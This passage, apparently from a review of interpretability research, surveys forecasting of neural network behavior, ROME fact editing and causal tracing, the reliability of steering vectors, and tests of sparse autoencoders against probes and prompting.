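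Explanations raised the scores only slightly compared with the variation between experiments, and they did not help one of the four observers. Their content also seemed to matter little. For the class "dentist", one method listed words such as "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed words such as "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against the class. Yet both methods led to an average score of 0.712 on the biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. Gains were clearest for classes that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance.

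Hiding the class names behind labels like "Class_1" stops the observer from solving the task directly, but it creates another shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that gives only the real name of the predicted class, with no information about how the classifier decides, and it beat every genuine method. They recommend including such a dummy whenever the labels are hidden.

### Forecasts from the training labels alone

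Some behavior on unfamiliar inputs is predictable without a copy, an explanation or any look inside the network. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, a network's outputs tend to drift toward a constant. This constant is close to the best output for a network that has to ignore its input:

f* = the value of f that minimizes (1/N) Σ L(f, yᵢ)

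Here the yᵢ are the N training labels and L is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. If L is the squared error, f* is the average label. For an ordinary classifier, f* assigns each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data, so a network trained on ten equally common classes should drift toward predicting 10 percent for each.

Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a test set was by training a small model to distinguish it from the training data. Across eight image and text datasets, the easier the test set was to distinguish, the closer the outputs of the networks they studied came to f*. The pattern held for three kinds of loss and two types of network.

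Their explanation is that activations on unfamiliar inputs align less well with the weights and shrink as they pass through the layers. The fixed numbers that each layer adds, called biases, then determine most of the output. Suppose a network estimates a person's age as 40 + 30h, where 40 is the average age in training and h is a feature between −1 and 1 that earlier layers compute from a photo. If heavy noise shrinks h from 0.9 to 0.1, the estimate falls from 67 to 43.

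This rule can predict the effect of a training choice. Kang and colleagues studied an image classifier that could abstain, with a reward of 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, picking the same class regardless of the image gives an average reward of 0.1·1 + 0.9·(−4) = −3.5. As images become less familiar, the predictions of a network trained to predict the rewards should therefore drift toward −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it should abstain more often. A network trained only to name the right class should keep guessing, because abstaining is never the correct answer in its training. Both predictions were correct, and the network trained to predict rewards got a higher reward on unfamiliar images.

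The rule has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which are altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when or how strongly it holds. The rule also describes an average drift, so it doesn't predict which wrong answer a network will give on a particular input. For the parenthesis classifiers, half of whose training strings were True, f* is 50 percent True, which doesn't distinguish the networks that accepted every badly nested string from those that rejected them all. Those strings combined familiar symbols in a new way, and the networks kept applying a definite rule to them. The drift is a more useful predictor for inputs that have lost the features a network relies on, such as very noisy images.

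### When to trust a surrogate beyond its data

The most direct way to justify trust in a surrogate is to compare it with the original on a random sample of the new inputs. If they agree on all 300 inputs in a sample, we can be 95 percent confident that they disagree on fewer than about 1 percent of inputs of that kind. Using the surrogate for the remaining inputs can save a lot of computation if it takes much less to run and there are millions of inputs to forecast.

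A test of a surrogate covers only the kind of input sampled, so a surrogate that passes one out-of-distribution test can still fail another. Friedman's one-hot copy matched the original on new bracket patterns but diverged from it on deeper nesting. The simplified code models passed the deeper-nesting test but did worse on other programming languages.

Without a sample of the new inputs, the forecaster has to know what the surrogate leaves out and whether the network's answers on the new inputs depend on it. A mechanistic explanation has an advantage over a copy here. Someone who knows that the bracket network needs fine differences in depth, and that the low-dimensional copy blurs them, can expect the copy to fail on strings where those differences decide the answer. But the explanation has to cover enough of the network. Friedman and colleagues could see how the second head used depth,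 but they had no precise prediction of how the network would represent depths beyond 10, because they had not worked out the layers that compute depth.

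## Predicting the effect of editing and steering a model

Researchers have tried to predict the results of rewriting single facts in a language model's weights and of steering, which means adding a vector to the model's activations to change its behavior.

### Locating a fact and rewriting it

Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights, answers "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the place where the model recalls such facts. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times:

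1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and the researchers record its internal state at every layer and token.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent "Space Needle", which usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they add the noise again but put one recorded state back, and let the model compute the rest.

The tracing effect of a state is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single state, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLP layers, which process each position separately, and little from attention. Meng and colleagues hypothesized that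 MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject at the last token of its name, and that attention heads later copy the result to the end of the prompt.

They tested this with an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats the last weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that turns a key k, the activations for a subject, into a value v, the information the layer recalls. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". It then changes W so that the Space Needle's key k\* produces v\*:

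Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

The matrix C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*. If C is the identity matrix and k\* is (1, 0), a subject with key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but the value for a subject with key (0.6, 0.8) shifts by 60 percent as much as the Space Needle's. The edit stays specific only if other subjects have keys sufficiently different from k\*.

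On a test with 7,500 false facts, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in almost every case, and in 96.4 percent of rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the right answer was more probable than the false one 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 87.9 percent on the rephrased prompts but only 40.4 percent on the similar subjects.

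Meng and colleagues also applied ROME at each layer in turn. Edits generalized best around layer 18, within the range found by tracing, and they took this as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Does the located layer predict where editing works?

That comparison used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) asked whether tracing a particular fact predicts the best layer for editing it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, gets right. Editing methods usually change layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of these facts elsewhere, for example in layers 16 to 20.

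For each fact, they restored five neighboring MLP layers at a time and measured the tracing effect as the share of the lost probability that this recovered. In one example, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. If restoring the layers raised it to 0.462, the tracing effect would be 0.5. They then edited each fact at nine layers with ROME and computed a rewrite score, the increase in the probability of the new answer divided by the largest possible increase.

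At layer 6, the default for GPT-J, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse where the tracing effect was larger. At most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict the rewrite score:

| Information used | Variance in edit success explained |
| --- | --- |
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Choice of layer | 94.7% |
| Both | 94.8% |

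The layer regression is a baseline that predicts each layer's average score, without using any information about the individual fact. Most of the 94.7 percent it explained probably reflects the failure of edits at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every other tested layer. That left little variation for tracing to explain.

The conclusion doesn't depend on this ceiling, because it held when Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with other editing methods and with four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average in these tests, which left much unexplained, but tracing added at most 3.2 points, and that was when the editing task used the same noisy input as tracing itself. Always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than following the tracing results.

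### Wrong place or wrong question?

Tracing may be bad at finding where a model stores a fact. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), which presents a tool for exploring such edits, gives examples in which rewording the prompt changed the traced location. For the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, tracing picked layer 16, 12 or 20 depending on the wording. These are only a handful of cases, but if a model stored a fact in one fixed layer, accurate tracing should pick that layer for every wording.

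Layers may also be too coarse a unit for locating facts. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) locates them in individual neurons and reports more successful edits than earlier methods that rely on causal tracing, with less damage to related facts.

Hase and colleagues favor another explanation, that tracing shows which states carry the fact while the model computes its answer, whereas editing requires knowing which weights can override that answer. They hypothesize, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." An edit in one layer could then outweigh information that the model accumulates in several others. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well. If so, tracing a single fact should not predict the best layer to edit within that range, and Hase's result fits this conjecture better than it fits Meng's use of editing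 as confirmation. Hase and colleagues have some reservations about their own hypothesis, because later layers depend on receiving the right information from earlier ones, and swapping layers arbitrarily can badly damage a Transformer.

Newer results mostly support the different-question reading, although the relationship between tracing and edit success varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that generate text by filling in masked words. Causal tracing, a gradient-based method and ablation of MLP layers all identified the same locations, so the localization was probably not an artifact of tracing. The correlation across layers between the tracing effect and edit success was 0.98 in one model, LLaDA, but only 0.33 in the other, Dream, because edits to Dream also worked in many layers where the tracing effect was low.

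In *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026), which examines conflicts between facts from different times, the relationship was even reversed. Patching identified the layer where a state from a prompt with a time cue changed the answer most. A correction vector learned at that layer was then added at an early layer where patching had almost no effect. In all four models, the vector corrected at least as many new cases at the early layer as at the layer where it was learned, and in Mistral it corrected 45 percent instead of 32 percent. Across layers, the correlation between patching's effect and the vector's success ranged from −0.67 to −0.98.

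*Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), however, found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. In *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), edits at traced layers scored 75.0 on a fine-grained test of generalization, and edits in the last three layers scored 70.9. But the last layers are a weak baseline, since GPT-J's last layer was the one where ROME failed. A fairer baseline would be a fixed layer chosen for its average success, which beat tracing in Hase's study.

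A good predictor could improve edits by choosing the best layer for each fact. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) applied ROME to 82 facts in English and measured the mismatch between each edit and the change needed in another language. For Hindi, the best layer ranged from 4 to 24, and no layer was best for more than 27 facts. But choosing the best layer for each fact lowered the mismatch only from 0.895 to 0.801, and it required information about Hindi that an editor working in English wouldn't have.

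### Can a successful edit confirm a location?

Researchers often edit the part of a model they suspect produces a behavior, see the behavior change, and conclude that they found the right place. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this argument on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. Following an earlier method, they trained a probe on each head to distinguish true from false answers and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Adding a vector to the output of these heads made the model more truthful, and doing the same to 16 random heads was much less effective.

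This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the same activation statistics determined both the choice of heads and the vectors. Wang and Veitch therefore used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads. The 16 selected heads could then match the result of fine-tuning across all the heads, but random sets of 16 often could too. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five matched that result on their own, and none of the five had an accurate probe.

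The truthfulness edit worked in so many places that its success does not single out any of them. Editing the selected heads still worked slightly better on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers instead of what it writes. The experiment covers one behavior in one model, but it shows that an edit at a suspected location must be compared with an equally well-optimized edit elsewhere.

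### How reliably does a steering vector work?

Researchers usually compute a steering vector from pairs of examples. For multiple-choice questions about a trait, such as a willingness to be corrected, they record the activations at one layer when the answer shows the trait and when it doesn't. The vector is the average difference between the two. They then multiply it by a number λ, which sets its strength, and add it to the activations on new questions.

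Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this on 40 datasets with two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they measured the logit of the answer that shows the trait minus the logit of the other answer, at seven values of λ from −1.5 to 1.5. They defined steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits these measurements.

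For example, if the logit difference on one question is −1, 0.5 and 2 at λ = −1, 0 and 1, the question's steerability is 1.5. If the logit difference on another question is 1, 0.5 and 0, that question's steerability is −0.5. The average steerability is 0.5, so the vector seems to work, but it moves the second question's logit difference in the wrong direction.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and on several datasets the vector pushed the model in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions, though not necessarily far enough to flip its answer. Part of the variation came from the format of the questions. Some vectors worked better when the desired answer was option B, and others when it was A. This bias remained even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options in the data used to build the vectors.

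They then added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and reused the vectors built without these instructions. Steering was weaker on average, but datasets that were easy to steer before tended to stay easy to steer. The rank correlation between the two settings was 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. These correlations help forecast which traits can be steered, but are of little use for predicting how a vector will affect the answer to a particular question.

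A forecaster could predict a model's steerability fairly well without examining it, by trying a vector for the same trait on another model. Steerability in Llama and Qwen had a rank correlation of 0.769 across datasets. Vectors also transferred somewhat better between prompts on which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a drawback because people mostly want to steer a model toward behavior it doesn't already show.

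The evidence has advanced only a little. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), a thesis, still starts from the unreliable effects and looks for their causes in the activations. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* offers one possible predictor, which is how consistent the direction is across examples. The correction vector worked best at layers where the activations of different examples shifted in nearly the same direction, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.98 across layers. This makes sense because one fixed vector can't match shifts that point in different directions.

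### Predicting interventions nobody has run

A researcher who only has to show that some intervention has an effect can search until one works, and Alpaca's random heads are an example of how easily that search can succeed. A stricter test requires the forecaster to predict the effects of a set of interventions before anyone runs them. The set includes interventions that should do nothing, so a theory that predicts every edit will work scores poorly.

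Tomaszewski (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, ran such a test on a tiny artificial network with 12 inputs, 24 components and one yes-or-no output. Despite the title, the forecaster in the main experiments is a separate statistical model, built from decision trees, that predicts the effects of some ablations from the measured effects of others. Tomaszewski designed the network so that he knew which components depend on each other, and hid this from the forecaster.

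The effect C of an ablation is the average squared change in the output probability, divided by that probability's normal variance. The interaction between two components is

J = C(both) − C(first) − C(second)

Two components that back each other up, like the copies in the two-copy network, have a positive J. If removing either one has an effect of 0.01 and removing both has an effect of 0.30, J is 0.28. If two components work only together, removing either one has the same effect as removing both. If that effect is 0.10, J is −0.10.

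The forecaster was always given the effects of removing each component alone. As the number of pairs whose effects it was also given rose from 4 to 56, out of 276 possible pairs, its error on the remaining pairs fell from 0.0335 to 0.0148 and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.629 to 0.883, averaged over 30 versions of the network. In a control that shuffled the results among the pairs, the error was 0.0740, compared with 0.0138 without shuffling, so the forecaster had learned more than the typical size of an effect.

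A much simpler baseline adds the effects of removing each component alone. Tomaszewski compared it with learned forecasters in another experiment with 20 versions of the network:

| Forecaster | Error on all held-out interventions | Error on interacting components |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add the two single effects | 0.0039 | 0.0538 |
| Learned from single ablations | 0.0410 | 0.0208 |
| Learned from single ablations and pairs | 0.0268 | 0.0278 |

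Adding the separate effects is much more accurate overall because most pairs don't interact, but it fails on the few that do. The learned forecasters do better on those pairs. However, the one trained on pairs does worse on them than the one that wasn't, so its advantage over addition isn't clear evidence that it learned the interactions. It correctly predicted the sign of the interaction for 58 of 60 backup pairs, but for only 18 percent of the pairs that work together.

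A mechanistic explanation could be valuable here if it identified which pairs interact, so that the forecaster could add the individual effects for the rest. This would matter more in a larger network. Anyone could test the 276 pairs here, but Alpaca's 1,024 heads form 523,776 pairs. Tomaszewski, who ran no language models, forecast which repairs would protect an image classifier against damage, and the forecasts had a rank correlation of about 0.69 with the measured benefits. But choosing repairs this way left the classifier no more accurate after damage than choosing among repairs tried directly with the same budget.

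All the held-out pairs came from the same network as the pairs used for fitting. Predicting what an edit will do in a different model is harder, as *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) shows for edits meant to correct failures of AI agents. In a Qwen model, a narrow edit at an identified location passed every test, while a method with 4.5 times as many parameters, trained on the same data, failed the retention test. In a Gemma model, the result was reversed. The researchers found that the direction for the behavior was nearly perpendicular to one for style in Qwen (cosine 0.12) but not in Gemma (0.52), and proposed that narrow edits work when the two directions are separate.

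They turned this into a rule, later revised it, and recorded what each version predicted for further models. For Phi-4, the original rule predicted that the narrow edit would pass, and the revised rule predicted that it would fail on retention. Both predictions were wrong, and they declined to fit a third rule to the same five data points.

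## Sparse autoencoders against probes and prompts

To build a steering vector, a researcher has to choose a trait and collect examples of it. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) requires no such choice. It produces a large dictionary of directions in a model's activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for. Many hoped that these directions would be the concepts the model uses. In 2025, three teams tested whether these dictionaries have any practical advantage over methods that explain nothing about the model. Two other researchers published a partial rebuttal in May 2026.

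### How a sparse autoencoder works

Single units in a language model are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. One proposed reason is that a model represents more concepts than it has units, so each concept is a direction across many units and the directions overlap. An SAE is meant to separate them. Its encoder turns an activation x, which here means the list of numbers at one layer, into a much longer list z. Its decoder then rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original from z:

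z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc)

x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the numbers b. In a common version, σ sets every entry of z below a learned threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each entry of z shows how active one feature is, and the matching row of W_dec is that feature's direction. Training minimizes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀

where the first part is the reconstruction error, ‖z‖₀ is the number of entries of z that aren't zero, and λ is the price of each active feature.

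Suppose activations have two numbers and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) is exactly 2 times the third direction. The first two directions can also rebuild it exactly, but that takes two active features instead of one, so with λ = 0.1 the loss is 0.2 instead of 0.1. The first two directions can rebuild the activation (1.3, 1.5) exactly too, again for a loss of 0.2. The third feature alone gives about (1.19, 1.58), with an error of 0.02 and a total loss of 0.12. Training favors this one-feature description, which throws away the small difference between the two activations.

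Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, has dictionaries of about 16,000 to one million features. Researchers usually label a feature by showing another language model the texts that activate it most and asking for a description. The public website Neuronpedia lists many of these labels.

Readable labels were one reason to take SAEs as evidence of understanding. Many features seemed to have a single recognizable meaning, even though nobody had told the SAE which concepts to look for. But the labels are weak evidence. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* reports that SAEs often get similar interpretability scores whether the network is trained or has random weights. Another reason was that changing a feature could change the model's behavior. When Anthropic researchers amplified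 a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of the Claude models in 2024, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

### Why compare with methods that explain nothing

Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. They have mostly measured reconstruction error and sparsity instead. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) argues that these measures don't necessarily track understanding, and that a method that improves understanding should also improve results on a real task that is hard to fake.

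The argument is strongest when it gives a specific reason to expect an advantage. Suppose a model has a feature for harmful requests. A classifier that reads only this feature can learn few accidental patterns from its training examples, such as differences in punctuation. An ordinary linear probe reads thousands of numbers and could learn any of these patterns, much as the toy probe read B from a network that only used A. So a classifier built on a few features should need fewer examples than an ordinary probe and work better on unfamiliar inputs. If it doesn't, either the features are not what researchers thought or another part of the argument is wrong.

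A critic had asked for this kind of comparison before the three tests were run. *EIS XIII*, a 2024 blog post, scores a new Anthropic SAE paper against forecasts the post's author had made about what the paper would do. For each thing the author had given probability p, the paper earned 1 − p points if it did it and lost p points if it did not. The expected total is zero if the probabilities are right, and the actual total was −0.74. The author considered the work useful for science, but saw no proof yet that SAEs could compete with other tools for diagnosing and debugging models.

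### AxBench: steering and detecting concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared about a dozen methods on two tasks, detecting a concept in a text and making a model write about it. It used two layers each of the open models Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, and sampled 500 concepts per layer from the labels of Gemma Scope features, so every concept had a feature with a matching label.

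For each concept, a stronger language model wrote training texts that express it. Adding texts without the concept gave 144 labeled examples. The detection test also included deliberately difficult negatives, which use a related word in another sense. For a concept about bridges over water, such a text might mention a dental bridge.

In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while a method pushed it toward the concept. A language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so 2, 2 and 1 give 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5, and a zero on any of them gives zero overall. Wu and colleagues used half the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to score the method.

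| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt that asks for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (fine-tuning a small add-on to the weights) | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen by its score on the examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
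| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | not tested |

(For detection, the prompt asks a language model whether the concept is present. The scores are averages over the four layers.)

Prompting was the best way to steer overall, and it beat the SAE feature on about 95 percent of concepts. One kind of fine-tuning matched prompting on the smaller model, but on the larger one prompting scored 1.07 and no other method scored above 0.78.

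The SAE's low detection score came mostly from the feature labels. When Wu and colleagues ignored the labels and picked the feature that best separated the training examples, the AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914 without using Gemma's activations, so a good detection score on this test is weak evidence about what Gemma represents. The word-counting classifier probably did well partly because the texts were written by a language model and have a uniform style.

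Choosing a better detector did not improve the steering score, which went from 0.165 to 0.157. The linear probe is a more extreme case, since it was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE. A direction that detects a concept may therefore be poor at producing it, which is again the difference between association and intervention.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the labels put the SAEs at a disadvantage, because automatic labels tend to describe particular words and miss more abstract ideas. They thought better labels might raise the scores.

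### Probing with little, lopsided or wrong data

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs in conditions where they thought SAEs should help. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. For each task they trained an SAE probe, a simple classifier that reads only the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five standard methods applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression, the usual form of linear probe. Most experiments used layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

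With many methods and many tasks, some SAE probe will score best on some task by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then scored it on new test data. They did this with and without SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE probes lowered the average test score slightly.

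They then made the data worse in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- **Imbalanced data:** between 5 and 95 percent of the examples in one class.
- **Noisy labels:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shifted data:** test examples that differ from the training examples, for instance in language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

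SAE probes gave no average improvement at any level of scarcity, imbalance or noise. On the eight shifted tasks they often did worse than logistic regression. (Validation data is misleading when labels are noisy or the test data differs, so in those two cases the team compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression.)

One of the shifted tasks, detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, shows what went wrong. An SAE feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" did this almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored 0.64 on French sentences. Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature was most active on the English version and inactive on the French one. Someone who trusted the label would have predicted that the feature also responds to *salon*. This failed prediction is about the feature itself, so it counts against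 the explanation more directly than losing a comparison with another method does.

The researchers also checked whether the probes relied on irrelevant features. They had a language model rank eight features by how relevant their labels were to the task, then dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the score on shifted data by 0.024 in the living-room task and by 0.052 in a logical entailment task. Both gains are small compared with the drop caused by the shift.

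Apparent advantages for SAEs tended to shrink once the baselines improved. Anthropic researchers had reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that take each feature's highest activation anywhere in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues used this method on 60 tasks, SAE probes won 19.6 percent of the time, up from 2.2 percent with the last token alone. But the competing probes still used only the last token. After the team added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' win rate fell to 8.7 percent.

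SAE features did help find mistakes in the datasets. One feature that responds to ungrammatical text often did not match the official labels of a well-known grammar dataset. The researchers asked three language models to judge 1,000 of its sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from 25 percent of the labels. On the sentences with doubtful labels, this feature was more accurate than logistic regression trained on the official labels. Another feature, which mostly responds to periods, separated human text from AI text because the AI text in that dataset more often ended with a period.

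Logistic regression could also expose both problems once the researchers looked at which sentences or tokens it scored highest. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels say the problems were considerably easier to find with SAEs in practice. They also doubt that their baseline would find an accidental pattern that was only the second or third strongest in a dataset.

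### Detecting harmful requests at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had a larger stake in SAEs because it had built Gemma Scope. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues published a test on harmful requests to Gemma-2-9B. They had expected a small set of SAE features to generalize better than a full linear probe.

The familiar data combined harmful prompts from one public collection with harmless ones from another. To make the task harder, the team wrapped some harmful prompts in jailbreaks, which are texts meant to get a chatbot to comply, and made some harmful-looking prompts harmless, for example by asking only how many words a text contains. The OOD data came from other collections. It used jailbreaks not seen in training and new ways of making prompts harmless, such as asking the model to repeat the text in capital letters. The training set had 4,046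 examples and the OOD set had 3,850.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar test prompts and above 0.999 on OOD prompts. No single SAE feature fitted even the training data well. A probe on about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on familiar test prompts, but was clearly worse on OOD prompts. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap with the linear probe.

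Part of the reason is that the SAE discards information, as in the example with two-number activations. Smith and colleagues trained one linear probe on the original activations and another on the SAE's reconstructions of them. The second probe's AUROC was 0.0018 lower on familiar test prompts and 0.048 lower on OOD prompts.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. Early on, one SAE feature separated harmful from harmless prompts very well but seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed such differences before training any probe, so the linear probe could not learn them.

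Smith and colleagues became less sure that even a very good SAE should win this test. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or it may depend on the judgment of whoever wrote the labels. The SAE's dictionary may also lack a direction that the probe needs. And an accidental pattern can have its own feature just as easily as a real one, and then reading only a few features gives no protection against it.

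Even so, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority and moved to other topics, such as comparing models before and after further training. They said their own result would not have justified this without negative results from other groups, including the two studies above. Successes against good baselines were rare, and they thought a big step forward should not be so hard to demonstrate. They kept SAEs as a tool for exploring unexplained behavior, but suggested the field had invested too much in them.

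### The 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated SAEs. Their results support a narrower claim than the one in their subtitle, which is that SAEs can outperform simple baselines.

The main change is how they match features with concepts. AxBench started from a concept and took the feature whose automatic label matched it. Jørgensen and Hansen started from the whole dictionary and looked for features that match tags people had given to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball" on the sports forum. A feature predicts a tag if it is active on a large enough share of the words in a post. They scored each pairing with a version of the F1 score:

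F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + c·FP + FN)

TP counts posts with the tag where the feature is active enough, FP counts posts without the tag where the feature is active, and FN counts posts with the tag where the feature is not active enough. In the ordinary score c is 1, but here it depends on how common the tag is. For a tag on one post in a hundred, c is about 10, which heavily penalizes features that respond to other subjects.

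Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts have the tag, and a feature is active on 60 of them and on 20 other posts. The ordinary F1 score is 120/(120 + 20 + 40) = 0.67, but weighting false positives by c = 10 lowers it to 120/(120 + 200 + 40) = 0.33. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only tags with enough posts, removed features that seemed to have little influence on the model's output, and took the 50 best feature-tag pairs in each forum.

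They also set a feature's activation to a fixed value α instead of adding a fixed vector. Because the decoder is linear and they add the reconstruction error back, this is the same as adding (α − z) times the feature's direction to the original activation, where z is the feature's normal value.

Jørgensen and Hansen chose the strength α separately for each feature. They describe this as a departure from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all features. But Wu and colleagues write that they chose the strength for each concept in AxBench, so this probably explains little of the difference.

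With the new pairs, steering Gemma-2-9B through SAE features scored close to AxBench's published LoRA result of about 0.6. That is well above AxBench's scores for SAEs, and above its scores for the difference between averages (0.32 and 0.16 on the same model). Prompting still scored higher. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their settings on one layer and seven of the forums, so the results on the other layer and the other four forums are some evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on the tuning.

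The comparison with LoRA is less secure, because LoRA's score came from AxBench and not from a run on the paper's own concepts. Those concepts were easier, and prompting scored higher on them than it had in AxBench, so LoRA might have improved too. Keeping only the best 50 pairs also shows which concepts an SAE can steer, while AxBench measured how well an SAE steers a concept that somebody else has chosen, which is closer to what a user needs.

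The evidence about the labels is stronger. SAE steering nearly matched prompting on the judge's score for whether the concept appears in the answer, and most of the remaining gap came from fluency and instruction following. Wu and colleagues had also found that stronger steering makes a model worse at following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" and don't recommend it for products.

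Jørgensen and Hansen were surprised that features chosen only because their activity matched a tag could also produce the tag's subject. Leaving out the filter for influence on the output made only a modest difference. AxBench had found no such benefit from picking the best detector. The results may differ because Jørgensen and Hansen could drop every tag that had no good feature, while AxBench had to pick a feature for every concept, however poor the best match.

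### What losing to a prompt shows

In the toy network with one internal unit that copies a, the explanation "this unit carries a" is true. Someone who wants the network to output 1 can set the unit to 1, or can set a to 1 in the input, which requires no knowledge of the unit. If setting the unit also disturbed other computations, changing the input would be the better method, but the explanation would still be true. Prompting a chatbot is like changing the input, with the further advantage that its developers trained it to follow instructions. AxBench therefore shows that SAE steering is a poor way to get a model to write about a subject, but not that the features are false descriptions of the model.

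Even if sparse autoencoders beat probes and prompts, that would not prove that their explanation of the model is correct. Adding a direction could make Gemma write about baseball even if Gemma normally uses a different direction to do so, just as editing random attention heads could make Alpaca more truthful.

Some of the results test more directly whether the features' labels are accurate. The living-room label led to a wrong prediction about French, but Jørgensen and Hansen's tags, which came from forum posts, correctly predicted what Gemma would write about in answers to unrelated instructions. (Judging the same answers against the wrong tags would be a useful control, since it would show how often a subject turns up by chance.) An SAE can contain accurately labeled features and still miss much of what the model represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and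 colleagues, 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9 percent of the true features in artificial data where these were known.

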